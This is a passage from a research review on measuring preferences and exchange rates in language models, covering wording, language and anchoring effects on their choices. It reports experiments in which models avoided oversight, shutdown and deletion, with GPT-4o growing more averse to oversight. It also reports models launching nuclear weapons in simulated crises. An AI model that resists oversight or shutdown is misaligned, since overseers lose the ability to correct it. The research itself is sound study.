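| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes, except at the top step | Yes | Yes |
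| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, except at the top step |
| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

The verdict on whether a model made a tradeoff was the same with numbers and with words in 16 of 18 comparisons, including those for the five models that never showed one. This fits Hung's result, but the agreement is partly superficial. Llama 3.1 405B took fewer points as the pain increased on the numerical scale, but not when the same threat was described in words. It was still classed as making no tradeoff in both cases, because most of its answers never switched clearly.

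A switch point on a verbal scale is hard to interpret if the model does not rank the words in the intended order. Command R+ gave up points for "extremely mild" pleasure more often than for "mild" pleasure, as if "extremely" made the pleasure stronger. Claude 3 Opus refused to play about three-quarters of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" but less than a tenth of the time when it was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues did not compare the scales numerically because of these problems and because the scales had different numbers of steps.

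There may be another reason why some models never switched. Gemini 1.5 Pro always avoided pain, however mild, and always took the points when the alternative was pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness and helpfulness may override finer judgement. A constant answer therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks a sense of intensity or has one that the game cannot reveal.

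### Coherence in the points game

Mikaelson and colleagues replaced pain with consequences that might matter more to an AI system: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight and deletion, with free time as a reward. They tested eight models at intensities from 0 to 10, with 50 answers at each level. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. But the researchers classed only five of the 48 as coherent and found no tradeoff in 26.

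The low figure depends heavily on the criteria. A model's willingness to take the points counted as coherent only if it changed in one direction, without any reversal between neighbouring levels. GPT-4o's response to restricted capabilities changed by 90 percentage points over the scale, but failed this test and counted as weak. With 50 answers per level, a model with a steady preference could easily score 48% at one level and 52% at the next by chance. Fitting a smooth curve to all the answers would be a fairer test. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

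Their "no tradeoff" category also includes models that behaved the same way at every level, as happened in 14 of the 26 cases. A model that always takes the points may give them more weight than the penalty, or may be following the instruction to maximise them. In the task by Delton and colleagues, a student who never switched counted as perfectly consistent. The students' 83 to 88% and the models' 10.4% therefore measure different things, and they don't show that people are eight times as coherent as models.

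Where models did switch, the switch points cannot be used as exchange rates between outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking the points at an intensity of 3.83 for oversight and 4.50 for deletion. The oversight scale measures time, while the deletion scale measures probability, with 10 meaning certainty. It is easy to understand why a model would avoid the points once deletion becomes about as likely as not, but the higher switch point for deletion does not mean that the model finds deletion slightly more acceptable than oversight.

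The researchers also tested whether the models were only protecting their ability to earn points later. They told the models that this was the final round, which should have made oversight or shutdown matter less. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, while GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switch point falling from 7.34 to 3.82. The test had only ten answers per level, so small changes mean little, but a simple plan to collect more points later would not explain GPT-4o's shift.

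Hung planned to check the 10.4% figure on newer models but did not complete the analysis. The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues remains partly a matter of definition. They tested whether a single set of utilities predicts most choices between pairs, while the other study tested whether choices change smoothly with intensity. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

### Stated preferences and choices in tasks

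Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models by asking them about a general principle and then about specific cases. For example, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one or two other people.

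The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the general and specific questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this difference is chance, because the researchers averaged absolute differences, so random errors could not cancel out. The questions also sometimes differed in substance. One general question asked whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing partners, while the specific version had the model play a man choosing between two women. The answers can differ without contradiction, because the first is about what most people do and the second is about the model's own choice.

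Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such specific cases are still hypothetical, because nothing happens to the model as a result. They made 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also mostly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and contradicted themselves less, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes.

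This makes it less likely that coherence is only a product of imaginary choices. But the models still chose between two options on the first line of their answer, before doing the work. Testing whether the work affects the choice would require offering the same pairs without it.

How well a model's stated values match its choices can depend on which answers the questions allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in abstract questions and in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the model always had to pick a side. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also let it answer that the values were equal or that it depends. A gap between stated values and choices can therefore come from forcing a model to state very weak preferences.

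Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, brought costs into the comparison. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost ten times as much as entering the room with criticism. In others, the room with criticism paid ten times as much as the favourite one. The table shows what share of the letters they read came from the favourite room:

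| Model | No coins | Favourite room most expensive | Room with criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 behaved much as their stated interests suggested, while Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly. With coins, only Opus 4 still read more in its favourite room than in the room with criticism. These shifts are hard to convert into an exchange rate because the models had no use for the coins and no way to know what they were worth. They also earned coins by entering a room, whether or not they read anything, and some went in and out repeatedly to collect more. Each figure comes from only ten sessions.

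The closest test to a welfare tradeoff ratio involves money for oneself and others. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard instruments, drawing on research that includes the SVO Slider. The same models then played three games in which a player's interests can conflict with the group's. The researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for mistakes and short-sighted planning, since a player may cooperate out of concern for others or only because it expects something in return.

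The preferences estimated from the standard instruments did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game had some predictive value for the others. This suggests that the models' behavior in the games reflected something stable that the instruments did not measure, which could be either a habit of playing in a certain way or a concern for others. The models were also instructed to act out 24 personalities with different priorities, so some of the stability may come from those instructions.

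## Wording, context and permitted answers in language models

Hung found that changing the question type can reorder a model's preferences. Smaller changes to a prompt can also change the answer, which is not always a fault. A 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure describe the same decision, so a stable respondent should treat them alike. But telling a travel assistant that the user's employer is paying for the hotel changes the decision, so a sensible answer should change too. Many of the changes researchers make to prompts partly reword the question and partly change the decision.

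### Exchange rates in different writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues kept the choice between two outcomes but varied the writing task in which the model made it. They began the prompt by telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video diary. After the two options, they told it to write in that form and state its choice. A neutral version had no writing task. The five models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, could write up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) before choosing.

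Each model compared every pair of the 50 outcomes (1,225 pairs) 20 times in each context. The outcomes included averting a death in one of seven world regions, receiving or owing sums from $1 to $100 million, and saving 100 animals of one species. The researchers fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each context and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero. They defined an exchange rate as one outcome's utility divided by another's. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2, the rate is 1.5.

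For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Hung cites this factor, which is an average over the models. Their own medians ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude. The factor compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and adding more contexts can widen this gap but not narrow it. Between two contexts, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55. Noise contributes to both figures, because noisy estimates would differ even if the rate were the same in every context.

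The factor exceeded about 22 for one pair in ten. Many of these pairs probably include an outcome that the model rates close to "no change", since dividing by a number near zero magnifies small differences. When the researchers divided only by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million, the median factor for human lives was 1.89.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between contexts, but that would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money. Suppose instead that $10,000 has a utility of 1, $1 million a utility of 1.5 and $100 million a utility of 2. If the utility of averting a death rises from 1.5 in one context to 2 in another, its ratio to the utility of $1 million rises by only a third, but the sum of money with the same utility rises a hundredfold. The factor of 2.47 therefore can't be compared with GPT-4o's ten-to-one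 rate, which is for trading lives against other lives.

The order of the outcomes changed less. Rankings of all 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts, though much of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as nuclear war against a small debt. Among the human-life outcomes, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71, and for Qwen3 30B it was 0.42. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

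A writing task can reasonably change some answers. Someone scripting a cheerful video might pick a different country as having "better vibes" than someone writing a news report would. Trhlik and colleagues do not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wants. But it is harder to see why writing a school essay should make a death matter less than a modification to an AI.

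Rewording the instructions had much less effect than changing the writing task. In a parallel experiment, Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the writing task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, rewording the instructions in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. About 5% of such tests would be significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect and rewording had little. The experiment covered only country preferences, so it gives no baseline for the exchange rates.

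### The price of a user's time

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to act as an assistant to someone who has just arrived at an appointment. The user can get part of the price back by waiting another hour, and the assistant must accept or decline. The researchers tried 100 refunds between €0.10 and €1,000, asked about each one five times, and fitted a curve to find the sum that the model accepts half the time. They then changed the prompt and measured this price again:

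| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, about "the user" | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| English, first person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
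| Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues say that the language used changed prices by up to two orders of magnitude. Llama's price rose even further, from €0.96 in English to above the experiment's €1,000 limit in Chinese. In English, Llama was the most consistent of the six models and gave the same price whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser.

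In Chinese, GPT-4o and Claude accepted less money than in English, while Llama and Mixtral turned down €1,000. The language of a prompt could be a legitimate clue about where the user lives and what an hour is worth there, but if all the models were responding to that clue, their prices should move in the same direction.

There is even less reason for the first-person version to change the answer, since the same person waits the same hour. Yet Gemini's price rose sixfold and GPT-4o's fell by more than half, so no single adjustment could correct for the effect in both models. The researchers also found an offer that Gemini accepted or rejected depending on one blank space in the prompt, even at temperature 0. A change that small may matter only when a model is already close to its switch point.

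Newer models' choices can also depend on the language used. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models decided whether to launch nuclear weapons in simulated crises, with 30 runs per condition. In the "desperate" scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs in English and 43% in Japanese. In the "balanced" scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario, so close to 100% that any effect of language would be hard to see.

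### How a hotel room is described

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price and six features, including the view, the cancellation terms and access to the hotel's club. From 240 choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar of price influenced the model, and calculated

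willingness to pay = influence of the feature / influence of one dollar

The derived exchange rate between money and one feature, club access, was HK$1,874 for Llama, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$849 for Gemini. An earlier survey of people put it at HK$437.

When the researchers deleted the prompt's explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by roughly half for all three models. When they added a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could use such descriptions to steer automated travel agents.

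The warning is reasonable, but these tests changed the information about the options as well as the wording. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one with no stated benefits, and a harbour with good sunsets is worth more than an ordinary one. A test of length alone would need to add words that give the guest no new information.

Converting the prices to US dollars did not change what the offers were worth, and most estimates stayed similar, though GPT-4o's value for club access became more extreme. Swapping the order of the two rooms changed the estimates more. GPT-4o's value for the harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while Gemini's changed little, from HK$264 to HK$241. Gemini was also the least sensitive to paraphrasing, and Llama the most.

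Information about the user affected these choices, as it should. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable, all three models gave more weight to comfort. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, even though no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. An increase makes sense because the traveller pays nothing, but the amount is unreasonable and arises because the formula divides by the influence of price, which was close to zero. Near-indifference to the number of lives can inflate the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues in the same way. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not estimate a rate.

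### When "no preference" is an option

Mazeika and colleagues derived their exchange rates between lives in different countries from questions that made the model pick one side. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from every pair of the same 11 countries on two rating scales. One scale had five points, with "no preference" in the middle, and the other omitted the midpoint, leaving four. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all the countries had identical scores. On the four-point scale, it ranked some countries above others, as it had in the earlier forced choices.

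Khan and colleagues' result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a stable ranking of countries. However, they averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they did not produce a figure to replace the ten-to-one rate.

It also leaves open why GPT-4o chose the midpoint. The model may treat the lives as equal and break ties in a regular way when it has to choose. Or post-training may have taught it to avoid saying that one nationality matters more, whatever it would do if it had to choose. A question that compares 10 lives in one country with 11 in another, and allows "no preference" as an answer, could separate these explanations. A model that counts lives equally should choose the 11, while one that avoids such comparisons should still answer "no preference".

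Neutral answers don't always change the result so much. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models for social stereotypes and let them skip a question instead of answering yes or no. The balance of the remaining answers rarely moved by more than five percentage points. This is compatible with GPT-4o's behaviour, because a neutral option can remove many decisive answers without changing the balance among the rest. GPT-4o gave no decisive answers at all when it had a neutral option. A study that reports only the decisive answers will hide how many the neutral option removed.

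Allowing neutral answers may also leave too few decisive ones to rank the values. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" to abstract comparisons of values, the models used those answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding these answers improved the match with forced choices in concrete dilemmas. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation between the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas fell to about zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained.

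The permitted answers also affect how large a wording effect appears. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 decisions, such as those about medical treatment and investments. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success, and the other the matching chance of failure. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

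The answer differed between the two versions of the prompt in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common was "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success and "no" when it mentioned failure. If "yes" and "no" had been the only permitted answers, some of these changes would have become reversals and others would have disappeared, but the results don't show how many of each.

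This is a clearer fault than most of the shifts in the hotel and waiting-time experiments, because the two versions contain the same information. Answers also differed much more often between the versions than between repeats of the same version. In a follow-up test, putting the probabilities into one standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, so a researcher can remove much of the problem before asking the question.

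### Answering at once or explaining first

A model that must reply with a single letter can't explain, hedge or refuse. Letting it write before answering changes several things at once, and the effects depend on the task.

When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country comparisons without allowing reasoning, the writing task made a significant difference in 41 of 60 tests, compared with 22 when Llama could reason. Reasoning therefore did not cause the context effect. Part of the increase came from steadier answers, which made differences easier to detect, and some of the shifts were smaller without reasoning.

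All six models that Cedro and colleagues tested required less money to wait an hour when asked to reason first. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55, while Llama's and Claude's barely changed. Most of the models sometimes made the apparent mistake of turning down money for waiting zero minutes, and some explained afterwards that such an offer was suspicious. GPT-4o and DeepSeek stopped turning it down when they reasoned first. That is some evidence in favour of reasoning, but it does not establish that the new prices for an hour's wait are better too.

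Software can also force a reply into a fixed format. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs drawn from 12 tasks, which included designing a sea creature, planning a pandemic and doing nothing. In one version they wrote freely, and a second model worked out what they had chosen. In the other, the software restricted the reply to one of the two options. The models preferred the same tasks to doing nothing in both versions, and preferred doing nothing to the same remaining tasks. But the strength of the preferences differed between versions, in some cases by more than the statistical uncertainty.

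The free-text version allowed both models to refuse, and they often did when both tasks were harmful. Their answers therefore gave little information about which harmful task they would avoid more. The fixed format forced choices that the models would otherwise have declined to make. It also gave them less room to reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of forcing a choice.

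### The same changes for people and models

Most of these experiments have no human comparison, so they can't show whether models are more sensitive to wording than people are. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does compare the two, using an existing experiment with 150 people. Each of seven models received the same questions, in the same order and under the same conditions.

Each question described four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. The respondent was one of the pirates and knew how much they themselves valued each item. In one example, the treasure was worth $236 in total and the respondent received a trophy and a jacket worth $73. Some respondents had to say whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping it as accepting it. The questions also varied in whether respondents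 could see how the remaining items were divided and whether they knew what the shares were worth to the other pirates.

The table gives the percentage of shares that respondents accepted before and after each change.

| Respondent | "Acceptable?" → "Keep or swap?" | Own share shown → all shares shown | Own values known → others' values also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 → 31 | 80 → 86 | 58 → 47 |
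| Phi-4 14B | 63 → 26 | 36 → 69 | 50 → 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42 → 28 | 4 → 43 | 38 → 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 → 27 | 33 → 45 | 40 → 29 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 58 → 36 | 77 → 73 | 55 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 → 46 | 33 → 14 | 27 → 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 → 26 | 34 → 19 | 30 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 → 26 | 33 → 19 | 30 → 26 |

When the question changed from "acceptable" to "keep or swap", people's acceptance rate fell by 42 percentage points, a larger change than in any model. Phi-4's rate fell by 37 points, and the other models whose rates fell dropped by between 2 and 22. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose by 21 points. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra barely changed, but they had less room to fall because both models accepted fewer than a third of the shares to begin with. Phi-4's drop was proportionally about as large as the human one.

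The pattern reversed when all the shares were shown. The human acceptance rate rose by 6 points, which was not a significant change, while the rates of six of the seven models changed by 12 to 39 points, some rising and others falling. Learning what the shares were worth to the other pirates lowered the human rate by 11 points. The rates for Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell by 11 points, while DeepSeek 70B's fell by 15 and DeepSeek-R1's rose by 17.

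People's answers can be consistent despite the 42-point drop. The pirate with $73 has more than a quarter of the $236, which is a good reason to call the share acceptable. Swapping is also sensible if another pirate holds items worth $90 to the respondent. Han and colleagues also argue that the two questions pose different decision problems, and their analysis of three models' written reasoning supports this. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often compared it with an equal share or with what the others had. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless they already had the best share.

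The scoring of swaps also makes the human drop harder to interpret. When people knew what the shares were worth to everyone, a substantial fraction made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense. They may have been satisfied with their shares, but the researchers counted these swaps as rejections. Most models never made such a swap, so part of the difference between people and models on this question may come from generosity, which is what a welfare tradeoff ratio is supposed to measure.

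A smaller change was to replace "acceptable" with "fair" in the yes-or-no question. This lowered acceptance rates across the models, as earlier research had found in people, though the advanced reasoning models changed less. The two words differ slightly in meaning, since someone can accept a share they consider unfair. Changing the pirates to siblings, competitors or refugees altered the decision being asked about less than the new wording did, and with few exceptions it did not consistently raise or lower the models' acceptance rates.

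## Anchors, answer ranges and equal splits

A number, a scale or an obvious compromise in a question can draw answers towards it, even when the wording stays the same. Any of these can change a measured ratio without changing how much the respondent cares about the friend.

### How an anchor changes a slope

Suppose a person whose true ratio is 0.5 is asked what amount for themselves would be exactly as good as $10, $50 or $100 for a friend. Without an anchor, they answer $5, $25 and $50. If the screen shows $30 as an example and each answer moves 30% of the way towards it, the first answer becomes 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 30, or $12.50.

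| Friend receives | True answer | Anchored answer | Ratio from anchored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $12.50 | 1.25 |
| $50 | $25 | $26.50 | 0.53 |
| $100 | $50 | $44 | 0.44 |

The anchored answers still lie on a straight line, but they rise by only $31.50 while the friend's amount rises by $90, so the slope is 0.35. If w is the fraction of the distance that each answer moves, A is the anchor and x is the friend's amount, then

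answer = (1 − w) × λx + wA

The slope is (1 − w)λ, and the ratio is (1 − w)λ + wA/x. The slope falls by 30% whether the screen shows $30 or $300, but the ratio depends on the anchor. With a $30 anchor, the ratio is too high when the true answer is below $30 and too low when it is above $30.

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that this person cares less about the friend as the sums grow. Anchoring alone can therefore look like a magnitude effect. Shrinkage towards a prior expectation of a normal amount can too, because it follows the same formula even when there is no number on the screen.

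An anchor can also distort the ratio without producing a magnitude effect. If a slider always starts at 80% of the friend's amount, the anchor grows in proportion to the stakes. The line then passes through zero, and the distorted ratio is 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59 for every sum.

Researchers can correct for the anchor's effect by using two anchors. If half the respondents see $30 and the other half see $60, their answers to the same question will differ by $9 on average. Dividing $9 by the $30 between the anchors gives w = 0.3, and dividing the slope of 0.35 by 1 − w = 0.7 recovers the true ratio of 0.5. This works only if near and distant anchors move answers the same fraction of the way toward them, which an implausible anchor may not do.

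### Tracking λ or tracking the slider

The Lambda Slider shows no example sum, but respondents could use its length as a scale of kindness. Someone might regard three-quarters of the way along as "somewhat nice" and put the marker there for every friend, whatever the payoffs. Qi and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They recruited 20 people and analysed the 16 who passed the attention checks. Each made hypothetical allocations to ten people they knew, twice on each of three sliders, which ran from −2 to 2, from −1.25 to 2.75 and from −2.75 to 1.25.

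Someone with a λ of 1 should put the marker 75% of the way along the first slider. If their answers follow λ, they should put it at 56% on the second slider and 94% on the third. If their answers follow the marker's position, they should put it at 75% on all three, and their measured λ would be 1.75 on the second slider and 0.25 on the third.

The average positions differed between the sliders and were closer to the first prediction. The log Bayes factor was 101.6, so the answers were more than 10⁴⁰ times as probable if people tracked λ as if they tracked position. Measurements of λ correlated at 0.78 to 0.83 between different sliders and at 0.88 to 0.91 when the same slider was used twice.

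This rules out the idea that people simply pick a spot on the line. But the Bayes factor compares only two hypotheses, and neither fits perfectly. The averages moved less than they would have if people had tracked λ alone. Qi and colleagues suggest that some answers hit the end of a slider and that others clustered where both people received the same payoff. A person who always equalised the payoffs would fall halfway between the two predictions, with a measured λ of about 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0 depending on the slider.

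A mild pull towards the centre of the slider would produce a similar pattern. The sliders were centred at 0, 0.75 and −0.75, so if every answer moved 10% of the way towards the centre, λ would differ by 0.15 between the two shifted sliders. Comparing two extreme rules cannot exclude a pull of that size.

The clustering at equal payoffs is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read off a ratio. In the first experiment, many answers fell at exactly 0.667, the position where both people received 65 units. Qi and colleagues account for this with an extra term:

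u = own welfare + λ × other's welfare − κ × |own − other's|

Here κ (kappa) measures how much a person dislikes a gap between the two payoffs, in either direction. When someone divides a fixed sum, each dollar given away costs the giver $1 and gives the other person a dollar, which the giver values at λ. It also narrows the gap by $2 as long as the giver has more. Giving is worthwhile up to the halfway point if λ is above 1 − 2κ, and beyond it only if λ is above 1 + 2κ. With a κ of 0.3, everyone with a λ between 0.4 and 1.6 will split the money evenly. People who split evenly can therefore differ fourfold in how much they value the other person's welfare.

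Two sliders can separate λ from κ. If x₁ is the answer on a slider where the respondent always has more than the recipient, and x₂ the answer where the respondent always has less, then

λ = (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂) / (2 + x₁ + x₂)

κ = (x₁ − x₂) / (2 + x₁ + x₂)

The formulas apply to one person's answers about one recipient, but the averages from the third experiment, 1.04 and 0.08, give a rough idea of the correction. They yield a λ of 0.41 and a κ of 0.31. The preference for equality also appeared with real money. People with a higher estimated κ divided the $2 more evenly between themselves and the Maui fund, with a correlation of −0.343 between κ and the distance from an equal split. So the clustering probably doesn't come only from a habit of lining up the two bars on the screen.

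### Starting points, ranges and lists

In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) varied the starting number in a question about value. They analysed answers from 320 people in six European countries, who imagined renting an apartment for between €700 and €1,500 a month. Participants named a middle rent such that a drop from €1,500 to that rent was worth as much to them as a drop from that rent to €700. Someone who values every euro equally should answer €1,100.

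Before answering, one group compared rent drops involving €860 and then €1,020, while another group saw €1,340 and then €1,180. On a scale from 0 for the lowest rent to 1 for the highest, the average answer was 0.42 after the low numbers and 0.49 after the high ones. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, or €56 for someone who used the full range. In a similar question about commuting distance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

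The shift in rent was 35% of the distance between the last numbers the two groups saw, but only 12% of the distance between the first ones. The 30% in the worked example is therefore within the range people may show, though towards the upper end. Sun and colleagues also point out that checking whether a person's answers are consistent with each other will not reveal the problem, because an anchor can shift all of them together.

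The average rent answer was 0.43 when people saw no starting numbers, and 0.45 or 0.46 when they saw both a low and a high number, depending on the order. All three averages lie between those of the groups that saw only low or only high numbers. Showing both numbers worked less well for commuting, where those groups averaged 0.39 and 0.40, no higher than the group that saw only low numbers. Leaving out the numbers seems simpler, but it requires people who can handle an open question, and the researchers had to exclude 84 people for giving impossible or identical answers.

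The limits of the answer scale can have a similar effect. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* (Attema, Krol and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 550 Dutch adults about trading years of life for income. In one question, people first chose between ten more years at their current income and ten more years at a higher income they considered comfortable. If they chose the higher income, the software cut the years at that income to 3, 5 or 7, at random, and had them choose again. Unless they now found the two lives equally attractive, they used a scroll bar to mark how many years at the higher income would make the two equal. The bar ran from 3 to 10 for people who had turned down 3 years, and from 0 to 3 for people who had accepted them.

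Many people picked the top of their range, so the answers formed several peaks. In this question, 45% of respondents gave up no life. Across the survey, about three-quarters of those who gave up nothing had earlier said ten years at the higher income was better than ten at the lower one. They then marked ten years on the bar, which meant the two were equally good.

Attema and colleagues suspect anchoring, but also suggest that people treated the question as a negotiation and tried to get the best deal. Others may have wanted to give up only two weeks when the smallest step was about five weeks. In either case, the calculation would give them an infinite value for a year of life. A slider for welfare tradeoffs could have the same weakness. If it asked what amount for oneself matches $75 for a friend, people who always chose the maximum would have a λ of 1.33 if the scale ended at $100 and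 2.67 if it ended at $200.

People choosing from a list may be drawn to the middle. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, gave 550 people lists of seven choices between gambles and other options, often sure sums of money. They kept the top and bottom rows of each list fixed but spaced the five rows between them in five different ways, and each participant saw only one version. In one example, the gamble was a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, and the sure sums ran from $53.60 to $57.

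People tended to switch near the middle row, whatever amount it contained. Beauchamp and colleagues estimate that being in the middle instead of at the end was worth 17 to 23% of the options' monetary value. One spacing of the amounts made people look as if they hardly minded losses more than they liked gains. When the researchers included the tendency to switch near the middle in their statistical model, all five versions gave similar estimates of people's attitudes to risk. The effect may be smaller in other experiments, because here people only marked where they switched and the software filled in the rest. Showing some participants the average payoff of each gamble did not change the estimates, so not every number on a screen acts as an anchor.

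In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre report no attraction to the middle of the list. Their participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in each of ten rows, and the riskier one became more attractive towards the bottom. When the researchers removed the last three rows, the share choosing the safer gamble fell from 71% to 58% in row six and from 34% to 18% in row seven. They reject attraction to the middle as an explanation for this drop because the share choosing the safer gamble in the middle row varied from 36% to 97% across the seven-row lists.

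That variation rules out only a pull towards the middle so strong that most people would switch there. A weaker pull would produce much of what Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found. Removing the bottom rows moved the middle up, and people switched earlier. Removing the top three rows put the middle at row seven, close to where most people were already switching, and choices barely changed. They favour a different explanation, that better options on a list make people more cautious. The effect survived when they reversed the list, but reversing a list leaves the same row in the middle, so a pull towards the middle could explain that too. In a second type of list, with sure sums against a coin toss, removing rows had no significant effect, but with only 83 or 84 answers per list, the test could have missed a modest one.

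Delton and colleagues used ordered series of ten choices. A student who always switched in the middle would be perfectly consistent and have a ratio of 0.55. The American students averaged 0.62 for a friend and 0.34 for an acquaintance, so they were not just picking the middle. They could still have been drawn partly toward it, which would make the gap between the two averages smaller than the real difference in how much they valued the two people. Comparing average ratios between the ordered and scrambled versions would help show how strong this effect was, since a scrambled list has no visible middle.

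### Numbers in a language model's prompt

Sun and colleagues distinguish estimation, which has a true answer, from valuation, which does not. Most anchoring experiments on language models involve estimation. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which comes from research on people. Researchers first ask the model whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then ask it to estimate the number.

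The anchoring effect in small models can be about as large as the one Sun and colleagues found in people. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), raising the anchor from 10 to 65 increased the average answer implied by GPT-2's probabilities by 4.9 points in one version of the prompt and 12.5 in another, or 9% and 23% of the distance between the anchors. GPT-2 dates from 2019, however, and is a poor guide to current models.

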